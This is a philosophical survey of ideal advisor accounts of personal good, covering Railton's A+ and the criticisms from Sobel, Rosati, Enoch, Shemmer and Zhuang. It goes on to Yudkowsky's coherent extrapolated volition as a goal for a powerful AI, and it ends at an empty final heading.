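# Ideal advisor theories of value and coherent extrapolated volition

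## Why define a person's good by what a better-informed self would want?

Ideal advisor theories are accounts of well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. According to these theories, something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want it. Peter Railton developed the best-known version in *Moral Realism* (1986), drawing on earlier work by Richard Brandt. David Sobel and Connie Rosati became two of its leading critics. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. His proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, resembles ideal advisor theories closely enough that it may have the same problems.

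Here, "good" means personal good, which Railton calls non-moral good. It can differ from what is morally right, since stealing an inheritance may well improve the thief's life.

### Where actual desires go wrong

Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of personal good into three kinds. Hedonistic theories equate a person's good with happiness. Desire-fulfilment theories equate it with getting what one wants over a lifetime. Objective list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them.

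Ideal advisor theories grew out of desire-fulfilment theories and keep their main attraction, which is that a person's good cannot be something that person is indifferent to. In the second of his 1986 papers, Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage him at all. Fanciullo takes this passage as a starting point in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* and notes that many philosophers accept the remark, though they disagree about how exactly to read it.

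People want some things by mistake, which is a problem for defining their good by their actual desires. Suppose a woman wants to drink what is in a glass because she thinks it is water, but it is bleach. Drinking it would be terrible for her. A defender of actual desires can reply that she really wants water, and wants this glass only as a means to it. That reply works less well for someone who wants a career in law for its own sake because of a completely false picture of legal work. This person is mistaken about the end itself, and has no deeper desire that would correct the mistake. Railton objects that wants often reflect "ignorance, confusion, or lack of consideration", as people find out in hindsight.

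The natural fix is to ask what the person would want if she knew the facts. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what she would now desire if she foresaw all the consequences of every course open to her and could imagine them adequately. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), tied a person's good to the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection with full awareness of the relevant facts. Theories of this kind are called full-information accounts.

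The simplest form of the repair also fails. Suppose a woman wants to see a film tonight but doesn't know when it starts. Looking up the time would clearly be good for her, but her fully informed counterpart already knows it and so doesn't want to look it up. If her good is whatever she would want for herself once informed, looking up the time is not part of her good, which is absurd. The same problem arises whenever a need comes from a shortcoming that the idealization removes. A man who cannot stop at one drink is better off staying out of the pub, but a version of him without lapses of rationality could go in and enjoy the evening.

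Asking the informed self for advice solves this problem. The informed self considers the actual person, including their ignorance and weak will, and says what it wants that person to want or do, rather than what it wants for itself. The woman's informed self wants her to check when the film begins, because she doesn't know. This change turns a full-information account into an ideal advisor theory.

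### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) had already used an idealized judge to analyze what moral statements mean, rather than what is good for a person. On his analysis, to call an act right is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth called the analysis "absolutist," meaning that it contains no term like "I" or "my society" whose reference shifts with the speaker (Campbell, 2018, *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*). Two people who argue about whether lying is wrong are then arguing about the same thing.

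Firth's ideal observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts. Its knowledge excludes ethical facts because defining "right" in terms of someone who already knows what is right would be circular. It is also omnipercipient, which means that it can imagine any situation, such as the suffering in a distant famine, as vividly as if it were present. It is disinterested, with no stake in the outcome and no favouritism towards any particular person. It is dispassionate, free of emotions such as jealousy or infatuation that distort people's judgements of those they know. Its reactions are consistent, and in all other respects it is a normal human being.

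Firth remarked that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God". In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe uses this phrase against him, arguing that if the observer is so far from human sensibilities, it is unclear how people could learn its reactions or why those reactions should bind them. Firth deliberately leaves love and compassion off his list of the observer's traits. In the passage that Campbell quotes, Firth reasons that they help a judge, considered purely as a judge, only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to accompany them, and he has already included both.

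Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, is explicit that in such theories an act is right because the observer would approve of it, and that the observer is not detecting a rightness that was already there. To the objection that we lack access to the observer's reactions, Kawall replies that a theory of what makes acts right need not also be a procedure for deciding what to do. He adds that people can predict a being's reactions without sharing its point of view, much as zoologists who cannot echolocate can predict the behaviour of bats. Defenders of ideal advisor theories can give the same reply, at least for everyday cases.

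An ideal observer must have no special tie to anyone in order to judge what is right. Judging what is good for a particular person, however, requires starting from that person's own tastes, abilities and attachments. An ideal observer might warmly approve of a man giving a kidney to a stranger, but its approval would not settle whether the operation was good for him. The ideal advisor is therefore an improved version of the person whose good is in question, and each person has their own advisor.

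This difference also changes how much disagreement matters. Responding to Firth in 1955, Brandt listed several merits of the theory, which Kawall reproduces. One is that it explains why people value advice from the knowledgeable and impartial, and why they discard old opinions that they come to trace to self-interest or lack of information. But Brandt also worried that ideal observers might disagree. Two of them could meet every condition and still react differently to the same act, since the conditions do not settle what each was like to begin with. If one approves and the other disapproves, it is false that every ideal observer would approve and false that every one would disapprove, so Firth's analysis gives no verdict. Thomas Carson was later less troubled by this. Ben-Moshe reports his view that if all observers agree on only some moral issues, the theory supports a position midway between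 extreme objectivism and extreme relativism. For an account of personal good, disagreement between two people's advisors is not a problem, because nobody expects the same life to suit both people.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed a test for a person's desires. The person repeatedly brings to mind the information that bears on a desire, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and he called a desire rational if it would survive the process or if the process would produce it.

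Despite its name, Brandt's procedure has no therapist whose authority might sway the patient. It also excludes praise, reward and moral language, so that only facts can influence the person's desires. It doesn't require omniscience, because Brandt limited the relevant information to what the science of the day and publicly available evidence can supply, and only so far as it would make a difference to the desire.

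Brandt required repetition because he thought people acquire many of their basic desires and aversions by conditioning, so hearing a fact once may leave an aversion unchanged. Someone bitten by a dog in childhood may know that most dogs are harmless and still cross the road to avoid one. Repeated, vivid attention to how dogs ordinarily behave could gradually remove the fear. Brandt expected the test to eliminate such aversions, which generalize from an untypical example. He also expected it to eliminate desires that depend on false beliefs, desires absorbed from parents or culture without any experience of the thing desired, and cravings exaggerated by early deprivation.

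The test is causal, so no one has to decide in advance which desires are sensible. This is appealing because the definition then assumes no values. Its weakness is that a fact's effect on a desire need not match the fact's importance. A sufficiently entrenched desire will pass the test, however foolish it looks. And a driver who pictured real crashes accurately and in detail every morning might lose all desire to drive, even though crashes are rare.

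### Railton's A and A+

Railton acknowledged a debt to Brandt, though he feared Brandt would find much of the result "wrong-headed". He wanted more than a theory of well-being. *Facts and Values* (Railton 1986) argues that the distinction between facts and values rests on insecure foundations, and *Moral Realism* sketches what a factual account of value would look like. For value to be real in Railton's sense, it must exist whether or not anyone believes in it, and it must shape what people think and do.

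Railton begins with subjective interests, which are a person's wants, conscious or not. He compares them to tastes. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of the properties of sugar, the person's tongue and brain, and the surrounding conditions. A want likewise depends on facts about the person, the object and the context. Railton calls such a set of facts the reduction basis. These facts are objective enough, but the wants that depend on them are too often based on ignorance to count as the person's good.

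So he idealizes the person. He gives the actual individual, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete factual knowledge of A's own body, psychology, capacities, circumstances and history, including the laws of nature that govern them. He also removes every defect in A's instrumental rationality, meaning A's skill at choosing means to his ends. The idealized person, A+, is not directly given any new values, so any change in his desires has to come from knowing, imagining and reasoning better.

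A+ then considers what he would want his non-idealized self to want, or more generally to seek, if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. He has a stake in the answer because he must consider occupying A's place himself. His answer is an "objectified" interest of A's. It too has a reduction basis, consisting of the facts about A and his circumstances that A+ would combine with his general knowledge to reach that answer. When those facts obtain, A has an objective interest. Something is non-morally good for A if and only if it would satisfy an objective interest of A. Railton puts this informally as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

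His example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country. Lonnie craves the familiar taste of a tall glass of milk and hopes it will settle his stomach. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which travellers often cannot detect by introspection. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and knows that plenty of clear fluid would soon make him feel better and even ease the homesickness. He also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find it. So Lonnie-Plus wants himself, if he were in Lonnie's place, to want clear liquids, or at least to act in a way that would satisfy that want. The reduction basis includes Lonnie's constitution, his existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, the effects of further dehydration on him, and the drinks he can get.

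A+ can compare options, so his views yield a ranking, and A's actual wants can be closer to or further from the top of it. If several options tie, Railton is content to say that A's good is plural. He also accepts the awkward consequence that some people may, because of how they are constituted, have objective interests in things that others find repulsive or wrong. He would rather criticize those things as immoral or philistine than insist that they could never be good for anyone. He treats moral rightness in a separate argument.

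Railton introduces Tad, a second dehydrated traveller, to argue that objective interests can explain how people fare. Tad wants clear liquids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Both acted on their wants, so the difference lies in how well those wants matched their interests. Lonnie would feel no better even if he were entirely convinced that milk was what he needed.

Interests can also reshape wants over time, through what Railton calls the wants/interests mechanism. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels awful. Still looking for something familiar, he buys two bottles of 7-Up, and a few hours later his mood lifts. He drinks more that night and wakes up much better. On later trips he reaches for the same soda or something like it, and eventually he develops a real desire for clear drinks, and an aversion to milk, when he falls ill abroad. He may never learn the word "dehydration",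 but trial and error has moved his wants towards his interests without any ideal reasoning.

Railton extends the mechanism from bodily needs to choices such as a career. In his example, a student takes courses in mathematics and philosophy and finds that philosophy suits her better than the career she had planned. He predicts from the mechanism that people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and that they will agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike and where trial and error works well. The support is mostly an evolutionary argument, which he says has a "breezy plausibility", that creatures who never came to want what they needed would not have lasted. The argument makes some tendency of this kind likely but shows little about its strength, and Railton concedes that a person can live a whole normal life without recognizing some of his most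 fundamental interests. Culture pools the experience of many lives, but it can also instil wants that conflict with the interests of those who acquire them.

### The fine print

Railton holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of the reduction basis, here the facts about his dehydration, which also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to want clear liquids. Summaries of Railton often reverse this and make the advisor's wants the source of value. Railton draws an analogy with an ideally informed person who would assign a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. The physical facts explain that judgment, and the judgment does not make the uranium decay at that rate. On what one can call the constitutive reading of a full-information account, the informed self's wants make something good for a person, much as the approval of Firth's observer makes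 an act right. On the epistemic reading, those wants are a way of finding out what is good. Railton's remark leans towards the epistemic reading, but not all the way, because the advisor still determines which facts are relevant. Countless facts hold of Lonnie, including the colour of his shirt, and the facts about his dehydration are singled out as the basis of an interest because Lonnie-Plus would rely on them in forming his want.

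Railton also saw that idealizing a person may disturb what it is supposed to measure. When A+ considers what to want in A's place, he might be psychologically unable to set aside the desires he has in his own idealized condition. Ordinary surveys have a milder form of this problem, since asking people about their preferences tends to change the preferences they express. Railton concluded that the theory needs a "perturbation theory", some way to correct for the interference, but he did not supply one. He denied that the difficulty alone justifies scepticism about interests. His view of the reduction basis helps him here, because if facts about A make claims about A's interests true, a distorted A+ would measure those interests badly without changing them. A strictly constitutive theory can't make this reply, because it holds that A's interests are whatever the altered self wants for him.

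A last question is whether a person has a single A+ at all. People do seem to have definite answers to small questions about what they would want if they learned a particular fact. If Lonnie were told what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Railton suggested that one might reach full information through a long series of such small steps, provided that their order makes no difference in the end, which he called "a big 'if'". The order could matter. A man who first learns how much money some charities waste may distrust later reports of their successes, while one who learns of the successes first may dismiss the waste. If such effects persist to the end, the same person has several possible informed selves who give different advice, which is the problem Brandt saw for ideal observers, now arising within one person. Sobel and Rosati later questioned whether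 full information leaves one coherent advisor at all.

Railton's other reason for optimism is that beliefs and desires vary together. People who differ sharply over careers or styles of life usually differ in their beliefs as well, and as their beliefs converge, their desires tend to follow. So if the description of A+ fixes all his beliefs, which Railton called "another big 'if'", it may fix most of his desires too. He added that with a general theory of how the two vary together, one could work out A's interests directly, without imagining A+. The pattern is familiar, but it is weaker evidence than he needs, because people with similar desires also read the same books and choose the same company, so their beliefs would come to match even if it were mostly desires that shaped beliefs.

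## Can one fully informed self judge every life a person might lead?

To advise A on how to live, A+ has to compare the lives open to A, which can differ enormously. The same woman might become a nun, a trial lawyer or a mother of five. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argued that defining a person's good by fully informed preferences is unworkable, largely because no single advisor could compare such lives properly. Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) criticized the same theories. Rosati asked why anyone should care what such an advisor wants, and whether the advisor would have enough character left to want anything.

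### How an advisor could learn about lives

Sobel's argument rests on two claims, which crazy88 and a co-author identify in a post on the forum LessWrong. The first is that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them. The second is that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of first kisses. Someone's first kiss could go in many ways. To know what each was like, an advisor would have to experience each as a person who had never kissed anyone, which is impossible after the first one.

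Suppose the advisor relies on reports and reads a complete and accurate description of life in a convent, including everything nuns have written about it. If some lives can be judged only from experience, the description will still leave something out, much as reading about grief does for someone who has never lost anybody. And if a nun and a lawyer both call their lives deeply satisfying, an advisor who has lived neither can't tell whether they mean the same amount of satisfaction.

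Anton Tupa, in a 2006 doctoral thesis, replied that an advisor could judge a life from the facts about it without taking the point of view of the person living it. He doubted that knowing what something is like has much to do with evaluating it. This is plausible for many comparisons. Nobody needs to spend a day being beaten to know that a day with a good book is better. An advisor who knew all of A's psychology could also predict that A would love pineapple without tasting any. But with whole lives, the predicted preferences can conflict. The advisor might correctly predict that the woman would prefer the convent after ten years as a nun and the courtroom after ten years as a lawyer. It would know both preferences and still have to decide which should guide its advice.

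The advisor could instead live the lives one after another and keep its memories. But it would then enter the convent with memories of the courtroom, which a woman who entered at eighteen doesn't have, so it wouldn't be living the life it was supposed to sample. To live exactly her life, it would have to forget the others and lose the information that was meant to qualify it as a judge. The order would matter too, since a convent might feel like a relief after thirty years of litigation but confining before it.

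Amnesia seems to solve the problem, and Sobel treats the version of the procedure that uses it as the most plausible. The advisor lives every life in turn, forgetting each one before starting the next, and then regains all the memories at once.

### Sobel's four objections

The problem arises even without amnesia, because a person's outlook changes with age. Idealizing the woman at twenty and again at sixty produces two advisors who may disagree. Sobel's "too many voices" objection is that the theory provides no way to decide which of them to follow. Favouring one age looks arbitrary, as crazy88 notes, and the claim that all the advisors would agree needs its own argument.

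Combining their views requires a common scale, which is also missing. Suppose the advisor aged twenty rates a life on the stage at 9 and a life on the family farm at 3, while the advisor aged sixty rates them at 4 and 6. Adding the scores puts the stage ahead, 13 to 9. But the numbers only represent how strongly each advisor prefers one option relative to others, so we can multiply all of the older advisor's scores by four without changing its preferences. The farm then comes out ahead, 27 to 25. Economists and philosophers face the same problem when they try to compare well-being between people, but here it arises within one person.

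A defender can accept the disagreement and say that neither life is better for her. Railton already allowed ties, but incomparability is different. If two lives were exactly tied, adding a pleasant week to one would make it better, whereas two incomparable lives stay incomparable after such a small improvement. A theory of personal good can leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as a definition of "tall" can leave some men of middling height unclassified. This answer is good for occasional hard cases, but much less satisfactory if advisors disagree about most careers and marriages, because people want guidance on those choices.

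Another objection is that when the advisor's memories return, suddenly recalling a life from a very different outlook may be quite unlike having lived it. A man of fifty can remember being infatuated at fifteen, and how intense it was, without recovering any sense of why the girl's every glance mattered so much. An advisor with hundreds of lives to recall would face this gap many times. The distortion is a problem even on the constitutive reading, because an advisor that cannot recover what a life was like isn't fully informed. How serious the problem is depends on how accurate the advisor has to be. Converts and people who change careers in middle age do compare their old lives with their new ones, and they seem to do it at least passably.

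Sobel also suggests that the process might drive the advisor mad. The obvious repair is to stipulate that the advisor is sane, just as the theory stipulates that it is rational. crazy88 raises the possibility that anyone similar enough to the actual person to set a standard for her good would go mad, in which case the stipulation leaves her with no advisor. That is a guess about human psychology, and a defender who is free to give the advisor unlimited powers of thought may feel equally free to make it resilient enough to stay sane, though each such change makes the advisor less like her.

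Finally, an advisor used to near-perfect knowledge and reasoning might conclude that its ordinary counterpart would be better off dead. That advice alone would not refute the theory, since death is sometimes good for a person, but Sobel worries that the advisor would be reacting to the contrast with its own condition. Someone facing severe brain damage might likewise think the life ahead not worth living because it is so much worse than their present one, although a person who had always lived that way might be content.

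Requiring the advisor to be benevolent might rule this out, but it would make the theory's definition of well-being circular. As Shemmer (2011) points out in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, to be benevolent towards someone is to aim at her well-being, which is what the theory is supposed to define.

Most of these difficulties come from requiring the advisor to know so much. Mark Murphy, in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999), observed that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape both Sobel's criticisms and Rosati's. Brandt restricted the relevant information to the science of the day, and the philosopher Bernard Williams, writing about reasons for action, asked only that a person have no false beliefs, so neither needs an advisor who has experienced many different lives.

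The modest condition also has problems. Don Loeb, another critic of full-information theories, objected in 1995 that tying a person's good to the science of her time makes it implausibly relative. A heavy smoker in 1900 could not have learned from the science of the day what smoking would do to his lungs, but it was still bad for him. The modest condition also leaves the problem of too many voices, since a woman of twenty and a woman of sixty can both be free of false beliefs and still want different lives.

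### Whose preferences would they be?

Even if an advisor could survey every life and stay sane, Rosati doubts that its wishes would have any authority. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains why. A person's good must connect with what she cares about, at least when she is calm and has the available information. But fully understanding her options may require emotional capacities that she lacks. Consider a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her advisor must empathize with them to grasp how much this hurts, and so may want her to be gentler. If she has no empathy, the advisor's wish may not move her. Norlin compares her to a person who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to.

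Rosati does not require the advisor to be the same person, in the ordinary sense, as the one it advises. As Shemmer reports, she allows that its reactions can carry authority if the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that led the person to seek it. She adds that becoming fully informed would change someone so much that they might acquire traits that should disqualify them as an advisor.

A related objection from Rosati is that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that personal ideals are themselves among a person's motives. The tactless woman may already wish she were kinder, in which case her empathetic advisor speaks to something she cares about. If she has no such wish, Beaulieu's reply gives her no reason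 to listen to the advisor.

Rosati also argues that the ideal advisor is not a coherent being. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy to picture, because eating either one leaves the eater's tastes unchanged. But choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of stubborn obtuseness means cultivating certain sensibilities or killing them off. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An advisor able to appreciate both would have to change from one sort of person to another, and might have no settled personality from which to prefer either life.

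Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, not that the advisor is impossible. Shemmer finds the argument more persuasive. In the version he attributes to both Rosati and Sobel, fully comparing two experiences requires occupying two conflicting points of view at once, which nobody can do.

Rosati's two arguments are hardest to answer together. If the advisor keeps A's character, A has reason to heed its preferences, but it may be unable to appreciate lives that suit a different character. Giving it the missing sensibilities weakens A's reason to heed it. Norlin suggests defining full information as everything the person is capable of knowing, a version he thinks Rosati might accept. This keeps the advisor recognizable, but it also limits a person's good by her capacities, so that a woman incapable of understanding friendship could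 not be worse off without it.

Shemmer restricts the advice instead. In his example, A is about to drink a glass of bitter lemonade, which he dislikes, believing it is gin. A+ wants him not to want it. If A's desire vanished without explanation, he would suffer an inexplicable break in his own psychology, and it would usually be unreasonable for A+ to want that. If A+ assumes that A knows everything A+ knows, the two become identical and A has no reason to ask for advice. Shemmer therefore supposes that A learns only that A+ wants him to have a certain desire. A thing is good for A if A+ could reasonably want him to desire it under that condition. This depends on whether A could rationally adopt the desire, which requires a justification that A, or someone he has good reason to trust, could in principle understand.

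The test gives the right answer when the glass holds petrol, because A wants to stay alive and evidence about the contents would persuade him not to drink it. Its answer about ice cream is odd. Suppose A has only ever eaten chocolate, and A+ has tried vanilla and likes it better. Vanilla serves none of A's existing aims, so Shemmer concludes that A+ cannot justify the advice and that vanilla is not good for A in the theory's sense. He does not recommend this result, but he thinks the restricted version is the only coherent reading of Railton. Because it clashes with ordinary ideas of well-being, he thinks we must give up either the theory or those ideas.

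A natural response is that A already wants to enjoy what he eats, and vanilla is a means to that. Shemmer rejects this response as circular, because desire theories are supposed to explain what pleasure is. But not every desire theorist tries to explain pleasure in terms of desire. One who explains it independently, for instance as a kind of feeling, can count the wish for pleasure among A's existing aims, so the advice about vanilla passes.

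### Why idealize at all?

So far the question has been whether the theory can construct its advisor. David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why the theory should include one at all. He targets the constitutive reading, often called subjectivism, on which a person's desires make things good for her.

Enoch compares idealizing a person to charging a watch's battery. Charging the battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows, and a charged watch tracks it better. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct, and there would be no reason of this kind to charge the battery. Similarly, informing people before consulting their desires makes sense if desires track an independent truth about what is good. Subjectivists deny that there is such a truth, so they seem to have no reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones, except that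 actual desires give the wrong answers. Enoch considers that reason inadequate, because one could devise any number of theories to fit the right answers.

Enoch also considers the philosopher David Lewis's suggestion that idealization may just extend the ordinary practice of checking whether something is good by imagining it more fully. He replies that people do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that values are there to be discovered. He exempts theorists who openly set out to revise the ordinary notion of value, and Sobel observes that many leading subjectivists, including Railton and Brandt, took this approach. Railton has a further defence, because an informed self can track the facts in his reduction basis.

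Sobel called the approach unworkable in 1994 but later defended it against Enoch. He argues that a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, a desire for the thing as falsely imagined rather than for the thing itself. If a person's good depends on what she wants, it is natural to ask what she wants when she pictures the option accurately. Idealizing is meant to give her what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of what the option would involve and how it would feel.

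A careful taste test shows how this could work. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order. The tester can choose these precautions without any idea of which flavour will win. They give the taster better access to the facts about what each flavour is like, and her liking then determines each flavour's value to her.

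Enoch also claimed that subjectivists should favour actual desires by default, because only those keep a person's good from being alien to her. Sobel answers that visitors ask locals which restaurants are good, and nobody feels alienated from a dish because she didn't yet know she would love it. The example also counts against Shemmer's verdict on vanilla. It is weaker against Rosati, whose hard cases involve people who would have to change before they could enjoy what the advisor recommends.

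The rationale avoids the arbitrariness Enoch complained of, but Sobel himself says that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it cannot provide the perfect forecast.

Sobel argued in 1994 that no advisor could have such a forecast of every life. He still regards informed-desire theories as the most plausible, and a partial forecast justifies some idealizing, since a person who has tasted three flavours is better placed to choose than one who has tasted none. But anyone who adopts Murphy's modest information condition needs a reason to think the omitted information doesn't matter, other than that including it causes trouble. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* and returned to the dispute in a 2018 review of Sobel's book defending subjectivism.

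### Interests that serve no further interest

Lonnie's interest in clear liquids depends on his interest in being healthy. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asks about intrinsic interests, which don't depend on any others. His example is David, who is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, though it is broadcasting only boring news. David doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. If listening to music is intrinsically good for him, his informed self would want him to want to go. But Zhuang asks how anyone else could establish from the facts that his informed self would want this.

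He sees three possibilities and thinks each is bad for Railton:

- Observers cannot know what the informed David would want. The account then relies on an unexplained personal desire, and Zhuang thinks it ends in a circle.
- Observers can infer it from David's present state, for example from his being a music fan. His good then depends on his current psychology, so it is not independent in the way a realist needs. The inference would also miss people who have never heard music and would love it.
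- Observers can infer it from David's idealized state. But the fact that an informed David would be a fan gives the actual David, who may feel nothing for music, no reason to go.

One might object that people share most of their basic interests, so observers can usually guess. Zhuang replies that this similarity explains why the guesses succeed but doesn't show that the analysis itself yields them. He accepts that the same problem affects Lonnie's interest in health, where he thinks the answer looks obvious only because nearly everyone shares that interest. He concludes only that the current version of Railton's account does not explain how facts give people reasons, and he allows that a later version might.

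The argument is weaker than it looks. Railton's theory is about what would make it true that music is good for David, not how an observer could find out. Not knowing David's tastes doesn't make the account circular, just as not knowing about a uranium sample doesn't make its rate of decay mysterious. It is also no problem for Railton that a person's interests depend on their psychology, because he required those interests to be independent of the person's beliefs about them, not of the person's tastes.

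The third possibility has more force, but only in some cases. A+ advises David as he is, so if David would be bored at the festival, A+ has no evident reason to send him. If he would love the music within an hour, that is a fact about the actual David, even if he has never heard any music. The difficulty remains where David would have to become a rather different person to value music, and in those cases Zhuang's objection is the one Rosati made in 1995.

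## What does coherent extrapolated volition ask an AI to do, and how far does it follow these theories?

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is about what goal to give an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, rather than how to define a person's good. It assumes that the programmers already know how to give the AI any goal they choose. Yudkowsky argues against using a short list of moral principles because human psychology contains hundreds of separate drives. An AI that served ten of them perfectly would disregard all the others, and might sacrifice people's liberty to keep them safe. The programmers could also be wrong about the ten. He proposes that the AI should instead work out what people would want and act on that. Nick Bostrom later called this kind of approach "indirect normativity", because the programmers specify a way of finding the goal rather than the goal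 itself.

### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his "volition" is for box B, because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. So far, this is the same correction that full-information accounts make for the woman who mistakes bleach for water.

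A harder question is what code Fred would want a benevolent AI to run. Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, would need years of education to answer, and he might write quite different programs depending on how those years went. Today's Fred might not recognize any of these future Freds. But he already has wishes that bear on the question. He would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

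To get from Fred to his volition, the AI needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic". It combines a model of Fred's mind with what the AI knows about the world and produces an estimate of what he would want. In principle, the AI is predicting what would happen if someone gave Fred new knowledge, had him think for a year, or let him grow up for another fifty. Yudkowsky defines three provisional measures of how far to trust the result:

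- Spread is the range of answers that the AI cannot narrow down. If the best it can say is that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas is spread out.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred's volition is muddled if he would reject a banana on getting one and complain if he didn't get one.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. At short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance he would need long education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious. At long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

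### The clauses of the definition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI acts on these wishes only where they converge and agree. It also extrapolates and interprets people's wishes as they want it to.

The diamond example falls under knowing more. Thinking faster applies when a person knows the facts but reasons poorly. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, when a week's thought would show them how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends this clause to include thinking more intelligently, though the distance grows as the results become harder for the present person to follow.

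The clause about the people we wish we were goes beyond correcting mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes to outgrow his hatred, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder and classes this as a medium-distance result.

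Growing up together means the AI should model how people would influence one another, rather than what each would become alone. Yudkowsky hopes this will capture the social forces that make people kinder. Under the convergence clause, the AI should keep options open where humanity's future depends on decisions people have not yet made.

The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. Before the AI determines Fred's volition, it checks whether Fred would want a particular desire to count towards it. The AI may also rewrite or replace the procedure if people would want that.

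### How the AI weighs agreement

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes are neither muddled nor spread out and nobody strongly opposes them. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so in his example a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60%. He gives no formula for weighing preferences. If we score the weak preference at 1 and the strong one at 8, the minority wins by 80 to 60, but this works only if one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's. CEV needs a scale for such comparisons across billions of people, and Sobel's advisors aged twenty and sixty lacked one even within a single life.

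Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect agreement. Some disputes rest on factual errors or bad reasoning, which extrapolation would remove. Hatreds also tend to cancel out. If Catholics and Protestants in Belfast each wish the other side harm, their wishes oppose each other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. This works when the hostile groups are about equally strong. A large majority's hatred of a small minority would not cancel out, and Yudkowsky accepts that such a majority might vote to disenfranchise the minority.

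Yudkowsky also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The power to command should therefore weaken much faster than the power to veto as distance and spread increase.

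A veto normally rules out a small part of the possible futures and leaves the rest open, while a command picks out a small part and gives up everything else. If the prediction about cheesecake is wrong, humanity has lost very little by protecting cheesecakes. This doesn't hold for every veto. An incomprehensible ban on vaccines could do far more harm than an incomprehensible order to eat dessert, so what matters is how much the veto rules out. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI must not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down.

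### Only a first step

Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic". It is meant to find out what humanity would want to replace it with, which might be another AI, a legislature or a constitution. This is why he does not have the AI just grant each person's own extrapolated wishes. A collective procedure can decide to hand control to individuals, but if the programmers start with individual control, no one can later change the rules for how individuals interact, and any mistake in those rules is permanent.

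The same concern led him to revise the proposal before he had finished the essay. If every change required compromise, removing that requirement would too, and humanity could be stuck with the programmers' first guesses. He therefore demoted the rules about coherence and influence to "auxiliary dynamics". Humanity might choose these later, and they belong in the first step only if they don't make that step too hard to change. He doesn't discuss the drawback that the rules protecting a strongly opposed minority and limiting what distant selves can command might not be in force when the AI makes its most important decision.

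One possible remaining safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who sees the predicted outcome and can approve it or stop the AI, but cannot adjust anything. Yudkowsky was unsure whether the design would need one. He refused to add a bill of rights because he thought the programmers would then be deciding for everyone else.

### Beside Railton's theory

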